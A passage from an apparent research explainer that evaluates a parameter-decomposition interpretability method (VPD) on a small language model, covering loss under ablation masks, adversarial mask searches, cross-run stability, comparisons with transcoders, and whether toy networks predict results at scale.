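| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The second layer has far fewer live subcomponents than the other layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect its decomposition is "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often.

In the toy model of superposition, five parts came out of a matrix of rank two. The language model has no such surplus overall. Its 24 matrices each have rank at most 768, so singular value decomposition could give up to 18,432 pieces in total, and VPD kept about half that many live subcomponents. Individual matrices may still have more live subcomponents than their rank. If the matrices have full rank, as trained weight matrices usually do, there are too few live subcomponents to reconstruct them all. The rest of the weights must be in the dead subcomponents and the remainder, which VPD treats as unimportant on almost every input.

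VPD uses an eight-layer transformer to predict the causal importances. The transformer's dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being studied. A predictor that large could learn to pick a convenient combination of pieces for each text, so a good test also has to vary the pieces that the predictor rejects.

### How much worse the model gets

The standard measure of a language model's performance is cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. The target model's average loss on new text is 2.71, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about one in 15.

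Bushnaq and colleagues measured this loss with several kinds of masks, always leaving out the remainder. They also expressed each loss as the fraction of its training that the target model took to reach the same loss.

| Which subcomponents the model keeps | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, undivided | 2.71 | 1 in 15.0 | 100% |
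| All subcomponents, whole | 2.72 | 1 in 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 1 in 17.1 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 1 in 18.9 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 1 in 20.5 | 8.0% |

The last column looks much worse than the loss because most of a model's improvement comes early in training. With only its important subcomponents, the decomposed model predicts about as well as the target model did after an eighth of its training. Researchers at OpenAI replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. With 16 million features, the resulting model predicted about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. VPD gets a similar figure while replacing all the layers, though of a far smaller model. The comparison also assumes that both models made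 similarly good use of their training compute.

The loss rises as the idle subcomponents are weakened, a pattern the toy networks did not show. It is 2.72 with all subcomponents at full strength, 2.84 with random masks, which leave the idle ones at half strength on average, and 2.94 with the idle ones removed completely. So the roughly 9,800 live subcomponents that VPD rates as unimportant at a given position do contribute something together. In the idealised pentagon, by contrast, the four idle columns can shrink by any amount without changing the output when one feature is present.

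### Why random masks stopped being enough

Bushnaq and colleagues report that training with random masks works in many toy settings, but that larger models revealed "several pathologies that we missed". They trained a second decomposition of the language model with the same settings but without the adversarial loss. They then searched for the worst masks and found some that made the output worse than random. The adversarial loss helped most when the idle subcomponents were scaled down to a small fraction of their strength.

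The size of the networks probably explains much of this. Suppose every idle subcomponent pushes some output up by one small unit. The pentagon has four of them, so the total push can be anything from 0 to 4 units. Random masks give 2 units on average, but about one draw in 24 gives less than 1 unit, so thousands of training steps test the low end many times. With 9,800 idle subcomponents, the total could be anything from 0 to 9,800 units, but random masks nearly always give a total within 2% of 4,900. Training therefore hardly ever tests the case where all the idle subcomponents are nearly gone. The decomposition can come to rely on half of their combined push, which fits the finding that loss is lower with random masks than with the idle subcomponents removed.

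This calculation exaggerates the effect, because the real subcomponents don't all push in the same direction. But it shows why a toy network with a few dozen subcomponents is a poor test of whether random sampling is thorough enough. SPD's success on such networks was therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on networks a thousand times as large.

### How hard to search for the worst masks

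Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens, using a new gradient search to look for the masks that would do the most damage.

They measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target model's predictions and those of the ablated model. If the target model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the ablated model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. An ablated model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277.

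| Search steps | Divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the ablated model's text is still not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, the model does far worse than uniform guessing, so it must be making confident wrong predictions. Setting all the target model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2. The longest search reaches more than half that value by changing only subcomponents that VPD marked as at least partly dispensable.

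Part of this damage may come from interference, which a search can exploit far better in a large network than in a toy one. Suppose a large network stores 10,000 circuits in superposition that are idle on the current input, and each adds noise of 0.001 to an output, upwards or downwards with equal probability. The noise mostly cancels, typically leaving a total of around 0.1. If a search can choose which circuits to keep, it removes the ones that push the output down and leaves about 5,000 that push it up, for a total of 5. That is 50 times the usual noise and could easily change the prediction, even if the decomposition is exactly right. With four idle circuits, the search would reach about 0.002, which is no more than the usual noise from four circuits. A correct decomposition can therefore be completely robust on a toy network, but complete robustness may be impossible for any decomposition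 of a large network.

To penalise systematic flaws without penalising this kind of noise, Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same mask setting for a subcomponent at every position of every text in the test batch. The noise differs from one text to the next, so a setting that exploits it on one text should do little on the others. They give the example of a researcher who deletes the subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. The researcher wouldn't choose those deletions to match the noise in an unrelated text, so a failure that requires such a match is harmless, but a flaw that shows up on many texts could spoil the edit.

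This defence only partly applies to the results above, because the test already used shared masks. The figure of 25.3 is therefore more worrying than if the search had tuned the masks for each text separately. But the search had 38,936 numbers to adjust (one for each subcomponent and each remainder) and only 65,536 positions to fit, so it could still exploit accidents of that batch. Applying the worst masks from one batch to fresh texts would separate the two explanations, because the damage would carry over if the decomposition has a systematic flaw and mostly disappear if the search was fitting noise.

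Bushnaq and colleagues say their decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that a much better one is possible. They want robustness so that explanations of single inputs add up. If one text needs one set of subcomponents and a second text needs another, a network with both sets switched on should handle both texts. A researcher could then build up an account of the whole model this way. They say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

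### Six subcomponents or 150

One prediction illustrates the effect of the stricter test. Given "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. To find which subcomponents produce this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new causal importances for this prompt alone, with a penalty that pushes each importance towards zero unless that makes the prediction of "her" worse.

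They did this twice. In one version the subcomponents were scaled by their importances and nothing else varied. That left six subcomponents, which form two paths through the network:

1. Four subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost". They pass through the first layer's MLP and the fourth layer's attention.
2. Two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely.

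This looks like a satisfying explanation. In the other version, the importances also had to work under random masks and the worst masks found by a search, and 150 subcomponents were left. The table gives the probability of "her" under each kind of mask.

| Masks | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled by importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Worst found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

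The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" if the others are absent or present in random amounts. But other subcomponents can push towards different words, and the six don't counteract them, though some of the extra 144 presumably do.

Even the larger set does not fully explain the prediction. The target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, while the set gives it either almost 1 or 0.443, depending on the masks. The value near 1 is too high because the new importances had to make "her" likely rather than reproduce the target model's uncertainty. Bushnaq and colleagues take 0.443 as a sign that the graph still misses some of the relevant computation.

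A test on the target model supports the stricter method. In the prompt "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket after "v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at that position lowers this to 0.015, so the model relies on them. Removing the same subcomponents from the 158-part graph for this prompt leaves the probability at about 1 when the masks equal the importances but lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, so only the adversarial masks reveal this dependence.

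The requirement that idle parts be removable in any combination is the clearest success for an idea that came from theory and toy networks. Ignoring it in the language model shrinks the apparent explanation of one word from 150 parts to six, though it had looked like a technicality in the small examples. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the other research that looks for small subnetworks by masking the rest, since most of it has no adversarial test.

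The larger graphs also overlap across prompts. For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his" and the strict method keeps 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 it keeps for the princess prompt, 95 are also in the prince graph at the same positions. The shared ones include those that respond to the verb, but not those that carry the information that the princess is female.

### Spare capacity stays unused, but the parts change between runs

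In the toy model of superposition, SPD didn't use its spare subcomponents to split the inserted identity matrix into finer pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether this also held for the language model by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents. All four runs ended with about 6,500 to 7,000 in use. This count is lower than 9,972 because it includes only subcomponents that become active at least once in a million tokens. The error and the number of important subcomponents per position also stayed about the same.

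Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same kind of test on transcoders, the main alternative for MLP layers. A transcoder is a very wide layer, with few features active at a time, that is trained to imitate an MLP. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. Of all the toy findings, VPD's resistance to splitting carried over best. They report this resistance in every other model they have decomposed, including a small one trained on simple stories.

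Another measure looks equally good for VPD but is harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many parts of a small decomposition have more than one close match in a larger one, which would suggest splitting. For transcoders, 57.0% of the features at a size of about 4,000 had more than one close match at a size of about 32,000. For VPD the figure was 2.7%, but this is partly because its parts seldom have even one close match in a run of a different size.

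Changing only the random seed gives the same impression. Five decompositions were trained with identical settings and different seeds, and each part in one run was matched to the part in another run with the highest cosine similarity. The average of these similarities is the same kind of score as the MMCS in the toy tests, but it compares two runs with each other instead of comparing a run with the known mechanisms.

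| What the comparison covers | Average best cosine similarity | Same, before training |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that subcomponents write | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Vectors that subcomponents read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Grouped components | 0.32 | not reported |
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 | not reported |

In the language model, a typical subcomponent is about 74 degrees away from its closest counterpart in another run. This is far better than chance but well short of agreement. If there were one correct decomposition and both runs had found it, the cosine similarity would be 1. In the toy model of superposition, SPD's cosine similarity with the true columns was 1.000.

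Arbitrary splitting of high-rank mechanisms is probably not the main reason that VPD's components differ between runs. Two runs could find the same mechanism but split it differently, just as any two perpendicular directions give a valid split of a 2×2 identity matrix. Comparing grouped components should then raise the score a great deal, but it only rises from 0.28 to 0.32. This isn't conclusive, because the grouping algorithm was not carefully tuned. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest instead that a trained network may have many equally good decompositions. That may be true, but it would weaken the reading of the toy results, which counts the method as successful when it finds the one right answer. The stable number of components shows that VPD doesn't add them unnecessarily, but because the components change between runs, it remains unclear which of them correspond to anything in the network.

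Transcoders trained the usual way, to imitate each layer's activations, agree much better across runs. When they are trained to reproduce the model's final output instead, as VPD is, their agreement score falls to 0.44 for the per-layer version and 0.35 for a version that writes to several layers. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from training on the output alone, because a layer could produce the same output in several ways and this training doesn't favor any of them.

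### Parts that span attention heads

The toy transformer had one head per layer, while the language model has six. Most of the language model's query and key subcomponents have weights in all six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as only weak evidence that the subcomponents work across heads, because a subcomponent can have weights in a head without doing anything useful there.

The test concerned how a language model's second layer attends to the previous token. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token, and other heads do so to a lesser extent. One query subcomponent, important at 96.7% of positions, and one key subcomponent, important at 99.8%, account for most of this. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query subcomponents changed little. Removing the pair's contribution from the attention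 scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens in the other heads that had it.

In this model, a single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent can make every position attend to the one before it, which they could not do in the toy transformer. This is possible because the model encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, so a pair's score depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the two subcomponents write directions that are 30 degrees apart, and each step of distance rotates one by 30 degrees, initially towards the other. The scores for distances 0 to 4 are then proportional to 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0, so the previous token scores highest. The real model rotates 64 pairs of dimensions per head at different speeds.

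The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent to make several heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. That key subcomponent is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation and brackets. The query subcomponent could be seen as one mechanism that both behaviours share, or as two mechanisms that VPD has not separated. The loss does not favour splitting it, because the model needs it at almost every position anyway. The same problem would arise with any two mechanisms that a model uses on nearly all text, but toy networks with sparse inputs avoid it.

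The ablations give these findings some support, but the analysis concentrates on the second layer, whose decomposition the researchers themselves suspect of being abnormal.

### Comparison with transcoders

If the parts of a decomposition really are parts of the network, they should also work under conditions they weren't trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once in two ways. In one, each replacement received the input it would have had in the original model. In the other, it received the output of the earlier replacements, including their errors.

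Transcoders did well in the setting they were trained for and badly in the other. The best ones trained on original inputs raised the loss by 0.18 when given original inputs. Transcoders trained this way raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's errors. Those trained on erroneous inputs did badly on original inputs. They had apparently learned to correct the mistakes of the earlier replacements, which the original MLP does not do.

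VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings and with one layer replaced at a time. It was the only method whose results barely depended on the setting, though it wasn't the best in every one. This stability fits what one would expect from pieces of the real weights, and no toy test checked for it. VPD's advantage over standard transcoders at a given number of active parts disappeared once the transcoders were trained on the same objective.

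Researchers also often ask whether a part is interpretable. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. After they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as standard transcoder features and better than transcoder features trained to reproduce the final output. This test measures whether the texts have something in common, so a part can pass even if it merges two related computations. One of the six subcomponents for the princess prompt responds to texts about women and to scientific texts.

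### Changing a part and watching the result

Editing a subcomponent can test a decomposition. If the subcomponent serves one purpose, the edit should change that behaviour and leave the rest alone. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed one of them to write strongly in the direction of the letter "o", which turns emoticons into surprised faces (":o"). The edit required no training data.

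The baseline for the manual edit was a small low-rank change to the same weight matrix, trained with gradient descent on either 10 or 947 examples. The manual edit had fewer side effects across the whole dataset than the change trained on 10 examples, but did worse on the tokens near the emoticons. The change trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit on both measures.

The edit had the expected effect, so the subcomponent has at least roughly the role inferred from its texts. But the choice of task favored the method. The researchers say they chose it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that deal only with emoticons. Repeating the edit on randomly chosen subcomponents, with the expected effect written down beforehand, would be a much better test of the decomposition as a whole.

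### Whether toy results predict anything

To find out whether toy networks are useful for developing these methods, a researcher has to check whether methods that do better on toys also do better on language models. A method's success on both doesn't show this, because it could come from an easy test in one setting and a lenient measure in the other.

So far, only one comparison covers both toy networks and a language model. It is between two variants of the same method, one trained with random masks alone and the other with an added adversarial loss. On many toy networks, random masks alone were already enough, which left the adversarial loss little room to improve the results. On the language model the gap was large, so testing only on toy networks would have missed the most important difference between the variants. APD can't be included in the comparison because it cannot run at this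 scale. With 9,972 components, it would need about 280 billion numbers, compared with about 120 million for VPD's subcomponents.

A proper test would rank several variants of the method on toy networks and again on a language model. Suitable variants would be training with and without the adversarial loss, with and without the frequency penalty, and with importance coefficients that are too low, about right and too high. The toy score would be the match with the known mechanisms. The language model score would have to be something that no variant optimises, because otherwise the ranking would favour the variant trained on it. Damage from the worst masks is therefore a poor choice, unless the masks come from one set of texts and the damage is measured on another. Better choices are the accuracy of predicted edits on many randomly chosen subcomponents, and the recovery of an identity matrix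 inserted into the model.

The toy networks would also have to be harder than the ones researchers have used so far, because a test can't rank the variants if they all score 1.000. The hand-written network that packs 557 small circuits into 1,000 neurons per layer would be a better test, because its many idle circuits produce noise, and that noise is where random and adversarial masks should differ.

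The number of variants also matters, because the two rankings would match exactly by chance half the time with two variants but only once in 120 with five. Each variant needs its own decomposition of the language model. For each one, going by the sizes and token counts that Bushnaq and colleagues list, running the network that predicts causal importances takes roughly twice the compute of training the target model. But they have already trained VPD with five seeds, four sizes and one version without the adversarial loss, so ranking five variants would take no more compute than those runs did.
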